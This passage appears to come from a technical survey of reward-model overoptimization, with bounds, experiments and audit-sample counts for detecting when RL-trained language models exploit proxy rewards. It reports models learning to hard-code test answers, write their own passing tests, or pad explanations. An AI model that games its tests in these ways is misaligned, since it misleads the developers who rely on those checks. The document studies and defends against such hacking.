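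The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to $n$ = 1,000 (about 6 nats of divergence), correctly predicted the results up to $n$ = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n selection for the same gain, partly because a policy can drift in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the true score. A peak measured with one method is therefore a poor guide to the peak for the other.

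A KL penalty didn't improve the tradeoff in Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs. Whatever the strength of the penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the policy settle sooner, which had the same effect as stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. They also found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Neither policy could manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues advise caution in applying the formulas to policies that can.

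### The first 2,000 comparisons

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A proxy that always gives the two responses even odds has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The proxies therefore needed more distinct labels rather than more training steps. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to get past the threshold, but Gao and colleagues mention that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this finding, so the threshold may not be general.

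Beyond the threshold, more comparisons led to higher gold rewards. But Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons, so developers can't use their laws to predict how much further they could optimize with ten times the labels.

### A ceiling on the gain

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit from a simplified model. The model has a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response has probability $p$ of being a suitable answer to a given prompt. Developers pick $M$ pairs of responses in advance, without knowing the rewards or which prompts will come up, and then learn which response in each pair has the higher gold reward.

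The starting policy chooses among suitable responses without regard to reward, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy can use all $M$ results, but its average divergence from the starting policy can't exceed $K$ nats. Aouad and colleagues proved that its gain Δ over the starting policy satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof derives one limit from $K$ and another from $M$, and the smaller one applies.

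The limit from $K$ uses a standard inequality. For any function $f$ of the outcome, the average of $f$ under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the old policy. Let $R$ be the reward of the chosen response, let $t$ be any positive number, and set $f = t(R - \mu)$. The starting policy ignores rewards, so under that policy $R$ is normally distributed and $e^f$ averages $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. The inequality becomes

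$$t\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

Dividing by $t$ and choosing $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which makes the right side as small as possible, gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

For the limit from $M$, note that $M$ comparisons involve at most 2$M$ different responses, of which at most 2$pM$ on average suit a given prompt. The policy knows nothing about the rewards of any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. Even if the comparisons revealed exact rewards, the policy could do no better than choose the best compared response that suits the prompt, or an unknown one if all of those are below average. Let $Z$ be the gain from doing this, which is either zero or the largest $R_i - \mu$ among the compared responses that suit the prompt. Then $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i - \mu)}$ over those responses, so its average is at most $(1 + 2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$.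 The exponential function is convex, so $e^{t\Delta}$ is no larger than this average. Taking logarithms gives

$$t\Delta \le \log(1 + 2pM) + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

This is the earlier inequality with $\log(1 + 2pM)$ in place of $K$, and the same choice of $t$ completes the proof. The ceiling also holds when people sometimes pick the worse response, because it holds even with perfect knowledge of the compared responses.

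The table shows the ceiling for $p$ = 0.01. The second column gives the divergence at which the two limits meet, and the last column gives the $n$ at which best-of-n selection reaches that divergence, according to the standard formula.

| Comparisons | Largest useful divergence | Ceiling on the gain | Equivalent $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.04 nats | 2.47σ | 56 |
| 10,000 | 5.30 nats | 3.26σ | 545 |
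| 100,000 | 7.60 nats | 3.90σ | 5,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.90 nats | 4.45σ | 54,000 |

Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by about a third. Developers would need about 82 billion comparisons to double it from 3.26σ.

Aouad and colleagues also show that comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which reveals their full ranking, guarantees a certain gain. When $M$ and $K$ are very large, this gain is at least about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. The logarithm of $\sqrt{M}$ is half the logarithm of $M$, so the guarantee eventually comes within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the ceiling. The gap is wider at realistic sizes. A million comparisons would rank 1,414 responses, of which about 14 suit a given prompt, and the best of 14 is on average only 1.7σ above the mean.

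Developers could do better by choosing each pair based on earlier results. A sorting algorithm needs roughly $m \log_2 m$ comparisons to rank $m$ responses, so a million error-free comparisons would rank about 60,000 responses. About 600 would then suit each prompt, and the best of 600 averages 3.1σ. Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive comparisons to future work, and their theorem also doesn't cover labels that developers gather during training.

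### Testing the predicted growth

To test the dependence on $M$, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They collected 300 separate pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. Then they ran best-of-$n$ selection on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached at any $n$.

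For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve in $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3% and a straight line in $M$ only 57.1%, so the data rule out growth that fast. But a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from the predicted $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve. When noise flipped about a third of the labels, $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. For the two larger proxies, the tests favored $\sqrt{\log M}$ by small margins when the labels had no noise.

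The two curves are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape over this range. They also have similar practical consequences. With 300 million comparisons, a thousand times as many as in the largest run, the improvement over the result at 600 comparisons would be 2.1 times as large as it is in that run under $\log M$ and 1.8 times as large under $\sqrt{\log M}$.

The experiment supports this slow growth better than it supports the model behind it. In the model, a response that has won its only comparison is expected to be 0.56σ above average. The experiment used separate pairs, and under the model's assumptions, no number of such pairs could support a larger gain. The new prompts also had new responses, about which the model's comparisons would give no information. Real reward models can score new responses because they learn features that many responses share. Aouad and colleagues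 treat $p$ as a rough stand-in for this generalization, but developers cannot measure it directly.

### Choosing how far to optimize

Since $p$ is unknown, developers can't read their KL budget from the table, but they can see how it should change as they collect more labels. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the largest useful divergence by at most log 10, or 2.3 nats. A team whose best-of-n results peaked at 5 nats with 10,000 comparisons should not expect to benefit from much more than 7.3 nats with 100,000. At 3 nats the ceiling is 2.45σ however many comparisons there are, so a budget that is too small wastes labels.

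A budget that is too large does no harm in the theoretical model, where the proxy assigns the same average reward to every response it has no information about. A real reward model can give such a response a very high score. The gold reward then falls instead of leveling off, and the ceiling doesn't predict how far it falls.

Developers can also hold back some trusted labels to find the peak before they deploy the system. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, do this for best-of-n selection. They sample responses from the starting model, score them with both the proxy and the gold model, and rank them by proxy score. If $r(u)$ is the average gold reward at proxy percentile $u$, written as a fraction, best-of-n selection earns

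$$\int_0^1 r(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

One batch of labels therefore gives the expected gold reward for every $n$. For large $n$, almost all of the weight falls on the responses with the highest proxy scores. At $n$ = 500, the top 1% of responses carry over 99% of the weight, so developers would get the most from their trusted labels by using them on those responses.

Khalaf and colleagues search for the $n$ at which this curve stops rising, relying on a theorem that it has at most one turning point. The theorem holds if $r(u)$ rises to a single peak and then falls, but not for every bounded true reward, as they state. For example, if $r$ is 1 between the 50th and 70th percentiles and above the 99th, and 0 elsewhere, the average gold reward is 0.26 at $n$ = 2, falls to 0.12 at $n$ = 10 and rises to 0.63 at $n$ = 100. Computing the whole curve avoids stopping at the wrong peak.

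### When a KL limit does not help

In the model with normally distributed rewards, a limit on divergence works because very high rewards are so rare that raising the average by 10σ would take at least 50 nats of divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this protection disappears when the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning the probability of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$.

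Suppose the proxy score of the starting policy's outputs exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for any $x$ above 1. Only one output in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by at least 10 with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the starting policy. Producing scores above 100,000 once in 10,000 outputs also adds at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.002 nats. A policy that goes further into the tail can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small divergence. If the true reward isn't heavy-tailed, such a small divergence leaves its average almost unchanged.

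The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might never find them, since it would have to sample outputs that the starting policy almost never produces. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. Scores on text from a chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for the token sequences that one of the reward models scores highest. Using the best one they found in 1% of outputs would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the starting policy and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

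Overoptimization can still occur when the proxy's errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that if such errors are also independent of the true reward, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. But Gao and colleagues saw it fall, which suggests that errors in real proxies depend on the quality of the output. For example, a proxy might be exact on very good and very bad outputs but noisy on mediocre ones. If the noise is large enough, the highest scores go to mediocre outputs that the proxy overrates, and strong optimization brings the average true reward back to where it began.

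Pass-or-fail tests like those in the running example can't have heavy-tailed errors, because their score is always 0 or 1. A KL limit still gives little protection against hacks that pass these tests. If the starting model writes a certain hack once in 1,000 programs, training can make it write that hack every time with a KL divergence from the starting model of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

### Requiring correlation on the starting policy

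Another approach uses trusted labels to measure how well the proxy tracks the true reward before training begins. *Correlated Proxies*, which defines a proxy by its correlation with the true reward, proves how much true reward a given increase in the proxy guarantees when that correlation has a positive value $r$ on the starting policy's outputs. It measures the policy's movement with the *chi-squared divergence*, the average over the trained policy's outputs of how many times more likely each has become, minus 1:

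$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right]$$

Chi-squared divergence lacks the logarithm in KL divergence, so it increases far more when a rare output becomes common. For the hack above, the KL divergence is 6.9 and the chi-squared divergence is 999.

Let $g$ be the rise in the average proxy score and $G$ the rise in the average true reward, each in standard deviations across the starting policy's outputs. Then

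$$G \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With $r$ = 0.8, a policy that raises the proxy score by 1 at a chi-squared divergence of 1 is guaranteed a true gain of at least 0.5. If the same rise takes a divergence of 4, the bound is −0.25, so no gain is guaranteed.

Estimating $r$ takes relatively few labels. When both scores are roughly normal, the standard error of a measured correlation is about $(1 - r^2)/\sqrt{N}$, or about 0.02 for a correlation of 0.8 and 400 trusted scores. But a bound based only on $r$ has to allow for the worst errors consistent with that correlation, so it permits only modest optimization.

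*Correlated Proxies* tested the idea on a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between repeated runs with the KL penalty. The experiment used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty, which in practice would require more trusted labels.

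Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replaced the bound with the exact worst case. They train the policy against whichever reward function would be worst for it, among all those that have correlation $r$ with the proxy. In standard deviations, any such reward is $r$ times the proxy plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The first part gains $rg$. The remainder has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, and in the worst case it falls as far as the policy's movement allows. The total size of that movement is $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and the part that raised the proxy accounts for $g$ of it, which leaves $\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$. The guaranteed gain is therefore

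$$G \ge r g - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

The guarantee improves from 0.5 to 0.8 for the policy that raised the proxy by 1 at a divergence of 1, because that policy changed only in ways that raised the proxy. At a divergence of 4, the guarantee barely changes, from −0.25 to −0.24.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in five settings, including traffic control, insulin dosing and a language model. It had better worst-case returns than the earlier method in all five and was competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case returns are partly to be expected, since the method optimizes for them. In each setting, they tried several values of $r$ and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose $r$. If the true correlation is lower than the chosen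 $r$, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Ensembles and training without a reward model

Developers can get more out of the same labels by training several reward models on them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five that differed only in their random seeds. They then optimized against either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-$n$ selection, neither method showed any overoptimization up to $n$ = 12,500, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the gold reward still fell unless they added a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced the final gold reward.

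An ensemble exposes an error only if its members disagree about it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) found that reward models built on the same pretrained model tend to share errors. Ensembles whose members had separate pretraining runs did better, but models trained against them still exploited errors that all members shared. Summarizers became too brief when trained for factual accuracy and too wordy when trained for quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Adding more reward models can't correct a mistake that they all learn from the same labels.

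*Direct alignment* methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly to favor the preferred response in each comparison. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models to write summaries with DPO and two related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well. Runs with a loose KL constraint peaked after only a quarter of the training data. For models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy at predicting preferences tracked the quality of the summaries, so developers could not have used either to tell that quality had peaked.

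## How many trusted checks it takes to notice exploitation

Developers need trusted checks of a policy's outputs to notice when it starts exploiting its proxy. The number depends on how common the hacks are and how small a change developers want to notice.

### Why the training record is not enough

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record can't reveal hacks by comparing two worlds that differ only in which accepted programs are correct. Suppose both training runs start from the same model and use the same random numbers. At the first step, the model writes the same program in both worlds, the tests return the same reward, and training makes the same update. The same reasoning applies to each later step, so the two records are identical.

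Knowing that hacks exist doesn't reveal which programs are hacks. Take a world with both hacks and correct programs, and build a second one by swapping the two labels on every accepted program. The training record is again the same, so a monitor gives the same verdict on any accepted program in both worlds. That verdict is right in exactly one of them, so the two error probabilities add up to 1, and in at least one world the monitor is wrong at least half the time. The swap also means that no update is guaranteed to fix the problem, because an update that makes hacks less likely in one world makes correct programs less likely in the other.

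The argument covers extra queries to the quick tests and penalties on KL divergence, since neither depends on which accepted programs are correct. It assumes that the tests accept every correct program, but it still holds without this assumption, because dropping it only adds possible worlds and keeps the two that cause the problem. The result is about guarantees, so a particular monitor may still work on a particular task if the developers know something that rules out one of the two worlds.

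### When the hacked share grows

Moya and colleagues also worked out when training shifts a policy toward hacks. They treat training as a smooth climb along the exact gradient of $p$, the probability that the proxy accepts an output. Let $q$ be the *hacked share*, the fraction of accepted outputs that are hacks. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct, hacked and rejected outputs. The hacked share grows exactly when

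$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2 > 0$$

The second term is never negative, and for given gradients it increases with $q$. Hacks that are already common receive more of the reward, so training reinforces them more strongly. The first term can have either sign. It is positive when a change that favors correct outputs over rejected ones favors hacks even more, which can happen because all outputs depend on the same parameters.

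In the simplest case, the policy has one correct program, one hack and one rejected program, each with its own adjustable score. The log of the ratio of hacks to correct programs changes at the rate $(1 - p)(p_H - p_G)$, where $p_H$ and $p_G$ are the probabilities of the hack and the correct program. The more likely of the two therefore gains on the other. A policy that solves a task 50% of the time and hacks it 10% of the time moves toward solving it, while one that solves it 10% of the time and hacks it 30% of the time moves toward hacking.

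Correctness can rise even as the hacked share grows. If acceptance rises from 60% to 80% for a policy that starts out correct 50% of the time, the hacked share has to climb from 17% to more than 37.5% for correctness to fall. In Moya and colleagues' simulations of simple one-step decisions, correctness rose when the hacked share started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell throughout when it started at 50%.

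In another experiment, a small language model was trained to replace digits in a sequence, with a proxy reward that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the proxy accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct, so the reward alone would not have revealed the problem. A correction based on audits of accepted answers reversed the decline in accuracy.

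### What outside knowledge adds

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about reward in general. It studies agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one. In one example, a robot observes a high reward while standing in the shower. If that reward is corrupt, the robot should do something else, such as baking cakes, but the reward for baking cakes might be the corrupt one instead. The paper's "No Free Lunch" theorem shows that without any assumption about the corruption, no agent can be guaranteed to perform well.

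The argument pairs each world with a mirror image, in which every true reward $r$ between 0 and 1 becomes $1 - r$ and the corruption hides the difference. Suppose a policy earns a total of $G$ in the first world, where the best policy earns $G_{\max}$ and the worst earns $G_{\min}$. The policy falls short of the best by $G_{\max} - G$ in the first world and by $G - G_{\min}$ in the mirror world. These shortfalls add up to $G_{\max} - G_{\min}$, so in at least one of the two worlds the policy falls short by at least half that amount.

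A programmer who knows the task can read the second-largest-number program, see that it fails when the maximum is repeated, and so rule out every world in which the program is correct. But we can extend that verdict to other programs only if we assume that similar programs share the fault. Developers can avoid that assumption by checking a random sample, which lets them estimate how common hacks are without knowing what they look like.

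### Counting the checks

The counts below come from elementary probability and not from a published experiment. If a fraction $h$ of outputs are hacks, $n$ random checks miss all of them with probability $(1 - h)^n$. To find at least one with 95% probability, developers need

$$n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1 - h)}$$

which is roughly $3/h$ when $h$ is small.

| Hack rate | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance that 100 checks find one |
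|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | almost 100% |
| 10% | 29 | almost 100% |
| 5% | 59 | 99.4% |
| 1% | 299 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10% |

By the same formula, if 100 random checks find no hacks, developers can be 95% confident that the hack rate is below 3%, but not that it is below 1%.

Checking only accepted outputs makes hacks easier to find. If 1% of all programs are hacks and the quick tests accept 20% of programs, including all the hacks, then 5% of the accepted programs are hacks. A 95% chance of finding at least one then takes 59 checks instead of 299. Spreading the checks over many prompts also helps, because outputs that GRPO samples for the same prompt often share a flaw. If verdicts within a group of eight have a correlation of 0.5, checking whole groups multiplies the variance of the estimated hack rate by 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, so 100 such checks estimate the rate about as precisely as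 22 independent ones.

Finding one hack doesn't show that the policy is getting worse, since the starting model may have produced hacks too. To show a decline, developers have to compare two checkpoints, meaning saved versions of the model. Suppose they check $n$ outputs from each and want a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time and catches a real decline 80% of the time. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$ standard deviations. The test sounds the alarm at a fall of 1.645 standard errors, and the real fall has to exceed that by another 0.842 to be caught 80% of the time. For a fall of $\delta$ standard deviations, this gives

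$$n = 2\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Detecting a fall of 0.35 standard deviations takes about 100 checks at each checkpoint, the number Ye and Benton use in their work on updating the proxy during training. Detecting a fall of 0.2 takes about 310, and a fall of 0.1 about 1,240. For a pass-or-fail check with a pass rate near 50%, 0.35 standard deviations is about 17 percentage points, so 100 checks reveal only a large decline.

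The hacked share of accepted programs is often easier to track than quality. In the opening example, correct programs fell from 50% to 45% of outputs while hacks rose from 10% to 35%. Detecting the fall in correctness takes about 1,230 checks at each checkpoint. Detecting the rise in the hacked share of accepted programs, from 17% to 44%, takes only about 33 checks of accepted programs at each checkpoint. This share can grow while the model is still improving, so a rise is an early warning but doesn't prove that quality has declined.

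### Testing repeatedly during a run

Developers usually want to test a model many times while it trains. With 20 independent tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Lowering the rate to 0.25% per test keeps that chance below 5%, but detecting a fall of 0.35 then takes about 220 checks per checkpoint instead of about 100.

Developers can use fewer checks by confirming each alarm with new ones. If they repeat the test on fresh samples from both checkpoints and stop only if the alarm goes off a second time, the false-alarm rate per checkpoint is again 0.25%. In a healthy run, they need the extra samples only one time in 20. But a real fall triggers both alarms only 64% of the time. If the decline continues, they get another chance to catch it at the next checkpoint.

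Quality under a proxy often rises before it falls, so comparing a checkpoint with the starting model would miss the decline until all of the gain was gone. Comparing it with the best checkpoint so far avoids this but introduces a bias, because a checkpoint can score highest partly by luck. Among ten equally good checkpoints with 100 checks each, the highest average is expected to be 0.15 standard deviations too high, almost half of the fall the developers are trying to detect. Measuring the chosen baseline again with new checks removes the bias.

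*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler rule, which is to stop a run when its evaluation score falls twice in a row and keep the best saved model. The rule was tested only on simulated training curves. In 60% of the simulated runs that used human feedback, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then dropped. The rest were healthy runs, in which the score rose throughout, apart from noise. The rule stopped 99.3% of the hacking runs and 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule based on plateaus in the training loss stopped only 38.3% of the hacking runs and 24.7% of the healthy ones.

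The simulations also varied the noise in each evaluation. The second column below shows the number of trusted checks corresponding to each noise level, assuming each check is pass-or-fail and half of the outputs pass.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Equivalent checks per evaluation | Hacking runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.03 | 278 | 97.6% | 2.9% |
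| 0.05 | 100 | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.08 | 39 | 77.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.12 | 17 | 69.6% | 14.0% |

These results probably overstate how well the rule works, because the healthy runs kept improving until the end, while many real runs level off. Three noisy evaluations of a model that has stopped changing come out in falling order one time in six. The simulated runs were evaluated after every 15% of training, or about six times in all. With six evaluations, a model that has stopped changing shows two consecutive falls 52% of the time. Stopping such a run does little harm if the model would not have improved further, but the alarm would not be evidence of hacking. Zhang, Sun and colleagues say the main validation still missing is a replay of the rule on real training records.

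### Stretching the checks with proxy scores

An exploited proxy can still carry some information about the outputs that nobody has checked. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, combines a few trusted labels with many cheap predictions. Let $f$ be the proxy score and $Y$ the trusted verdict. Developers score $N$ outputs with the proxy alone and check $n$ others with both, and estimate average quality as

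$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

For example, suppose 80% of 10,000 programs pass the quick tests. Among 200 other programs chosen at random, 82% pass the quick tests and 46% pass the full suite. The average correction is 0.46 − 0.82 = −0.36, so the estimate is 0.80 − 0.36 = 0.44. The estimate is right on average, however bad the proxy is, because the checked programs measure the proxy's bias.

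A poor proxy can still make the estimate noisier. When $N$ is large, the variance is $\text{Var}(Y - f)/n$. If the two scores have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$, this is $2(1 - \rho)$ times the variance without the proxy, so the proxy does harm whenever $\rho$ is below 0.5. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by multiplying the proxy scores by a weight $\lambda$, which the method chooses from the data. For large $N$, the variance becomes

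$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2 - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(Y, f)}{n}$$

The best weight is $\lambda = \text{Cov}(Y, f)/\sigma_f^2$, which gives a variance of $\sigma_Y^2(1 - \rho^2)/n$. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) turns this into a rule for planning studies, in which using the proxy multiplies the number of trusted labels needed by about $1 - \rho^2$. The comparison that took 100 checks per checkpoint would take about 20 with a correlation of 0.9, about 50 with 0.7 and about 90 with 0.3. At 20 checks, though, the weight is hard to estimate, so the saving would be smaller.

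The trouble is that exploitation lowers $\rho$. When the proxy accepts every correct output,

$$\rho^2 = \frac{p_G\,(1 - p)}{p\,(1 - p_G)}$$

The table applies this formula to the running example and to Moya and colleagues' language model after training.

| Policy | Correct | Hacks | $\rho^2$ | Checks needed, compared with no proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, before | 50% | 10% | 0.67 | 33% |
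| Running example, after | 45% | 35% | 0.20 | 80% |
| Moya and colleagues' model | 2.2% | 97.2% | 0.0001 | almost 100% |

Once the proxy accepts nearly everything, its scores hardly vary, so they can't explain any variation in quality. Developers who plan around the correlation they measured before training will therefore run too few checks. In the running example, they would plan about 410 checks per checkpoint to detect the fall from 50% to 45%, but they would need about 690.

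Using the same prompts at both checkpoints doesn't avoid this. Chen and colleagues show that the saving then depends on how well changes in the proxy score track changes in the trusted score. When a policy replaces a correct program with a hack, the trusted score falls by 1 and the proxy score stays the same.

### The limit on savings from a model judge

The proxy is often another language model that acts as a judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that with pass-or-fail scores and randomly chosen checks, no unbiased method can use the judge to make each trusted label count for more than $1/(1 - \rho^2)$ labels. It also proves that this limit is at most two if the judge agrees with the trusted verdict at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right.

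Suppose the model is right with probability $b$. Always guessing that it is right gives an error rate of $1 - b$, and following the judge does no better, so the best guess based on the judge's verdict is wrong at least $1 - b$ of the time. If that guess is wrong with probability $e \le 1/2$ for a given verdict, the remaining variance is $e(1 - e)$, which is at least $e/2$. Averaged over verdicts, the remaining variance is at least $(1 - b)/2$. Dividing by the original variance, $b(1 - b)$, shows that at least $1/(2b)$ of it remains, so each label used with the judge is worth at most $2b$ labels used alone. For a model that is right 80% of the time, that limit is 1.6.

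A judge can often agree with the trusted verdict without reducing the number of trusted checks needed. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge approves 90% of its answers at random. The judge agrees with the trusted verdict 82% of the time, and its approval rate equals the model's accuracy, but its verdicts can't reduce the number of checks because they don't depend on whether an answer is right.

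Dorner and colleagues measured how much a model judge could reduce the number of labels needed on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the reduction exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express its confidence as a probability helped a little. The limit doesn't apply where judging is much easier than doing the task. Before training, the policy in the running example is right 50% of the time and the quick tests agree with the full suite 90% of the time, so the tests reduce the labels needed by a factor of three. After training, that factor is only about 1.3.

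### Predicting exploitation before training

Trusted checks on a running policy reveal hacks only after the policy has produced them. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict the damage by testing the proxy before training. It uses a task in which a program can compute the true reward exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role, and a language model must explain each decision by naming the features that caused it. The true reward is high if the model names the features that matter and leaves out the rest.

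Their audit uses prepared explanations, some faithful, some incomplete and some padded with irrelevant features. It measures the *selection error*, which is how often the proxy scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error, and whether the proxy's scores are too high or too low on average. They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters against each proxy for 150 steps, starting from a true score of 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, they are from two runs.

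| Proxy | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Rewards naming enough features to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Rewards naming the relevant features, with no penalty for extras | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Rewards only the right decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |

The second and third proxies score explanations too high, and the model exploited both by listing more features. In one run, the second proxy's score reached 0.940 on new cases while the true score fell to 0.667. The proxy that rewards only the decision gave nearly every output full reward, so all the advantages were zero in 137 of the 150 steps and the model learned almost nothing. A language-model judge did no measurable harm, with a final score of 0.865. The researchers had expected hacking because the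 judge scored the model's outputs too high at the start of training, but the audit had found that it ranked explanations well.

Across these runs, the damage was roughly proportional to the selection error times the share of steps in which the model learned anything. When that product was the same, proxies that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted this relation after the runs, then repeated the experiment with different software, models and settings. The second proxy in the table did damage in all 10 repeat runs, and clearly in 7 of them. But the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, and they couldn't explain the difference. The audit can therefore help developers choose between proxies, but it can't predict how much quality they will lose.

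The audit also works only for exploits that someone thinks of in advance. It caught padding because the prepared explanations included padded ones. Without a program that computes the true reward, developers would have to pay for trusted judgments of these explanations. With 100 independent pairs, a selection error of 0.21 has a standard error of about 0.04, which is small enough to distinguish it from zero but not from the third proxy's 0.13.

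*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts when hacking will take over, defined as the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs are hacks. The researchers trained models on programming problems with a known loophole. In one version, the model could write its own test function and pass automatically. In another, it could hard-code the answers to visible example tests. A higher rate of hacking before training did not always lead to an earlier takeover, which fits Moya and colleagues' finding that growth also depends on how the outputs share parameters.

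The simulator in *SimHack* tracks the probabilities of a correct program, a hack and any other result for each problem, without using a language model. It draws a batch of results, then adjusts the probabilities on all problems according to rules learned from real training runs. Deng and colleagues fitted it to 10 runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then compared its predictions for eight training setups of a 4-billion-parameter model with 10 real runs of each setup. The predicted median takeover step was off by 11.3% on average. Estimating it from five real runs of the same setup gave an error of 23.5%, because takeover times vary widely between runs.

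They also used the simulator to choose four ways of ordering the problems, and confirmed the choice with real training. With these orderings, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four standard ones. Starting with easy problems made hacking dominant sooner, perhaps because the hard problems that come later yield few correct programs to compete with hacks.

This method reduces the computation needed, but not the number of trusted labels. To fit the simulator, Deng and colleagues had to label each sampled program as correct, a hack or neither, which they did with a full set of tests. Their 325 runs contain over 19 million outputs, or about 59,000 per run, so 10 runs of average size would need almost 600,000 labels. That is practical when the trusted check is a program that developers have the resources to run on smaller models, but not when it is an expert's judgment.

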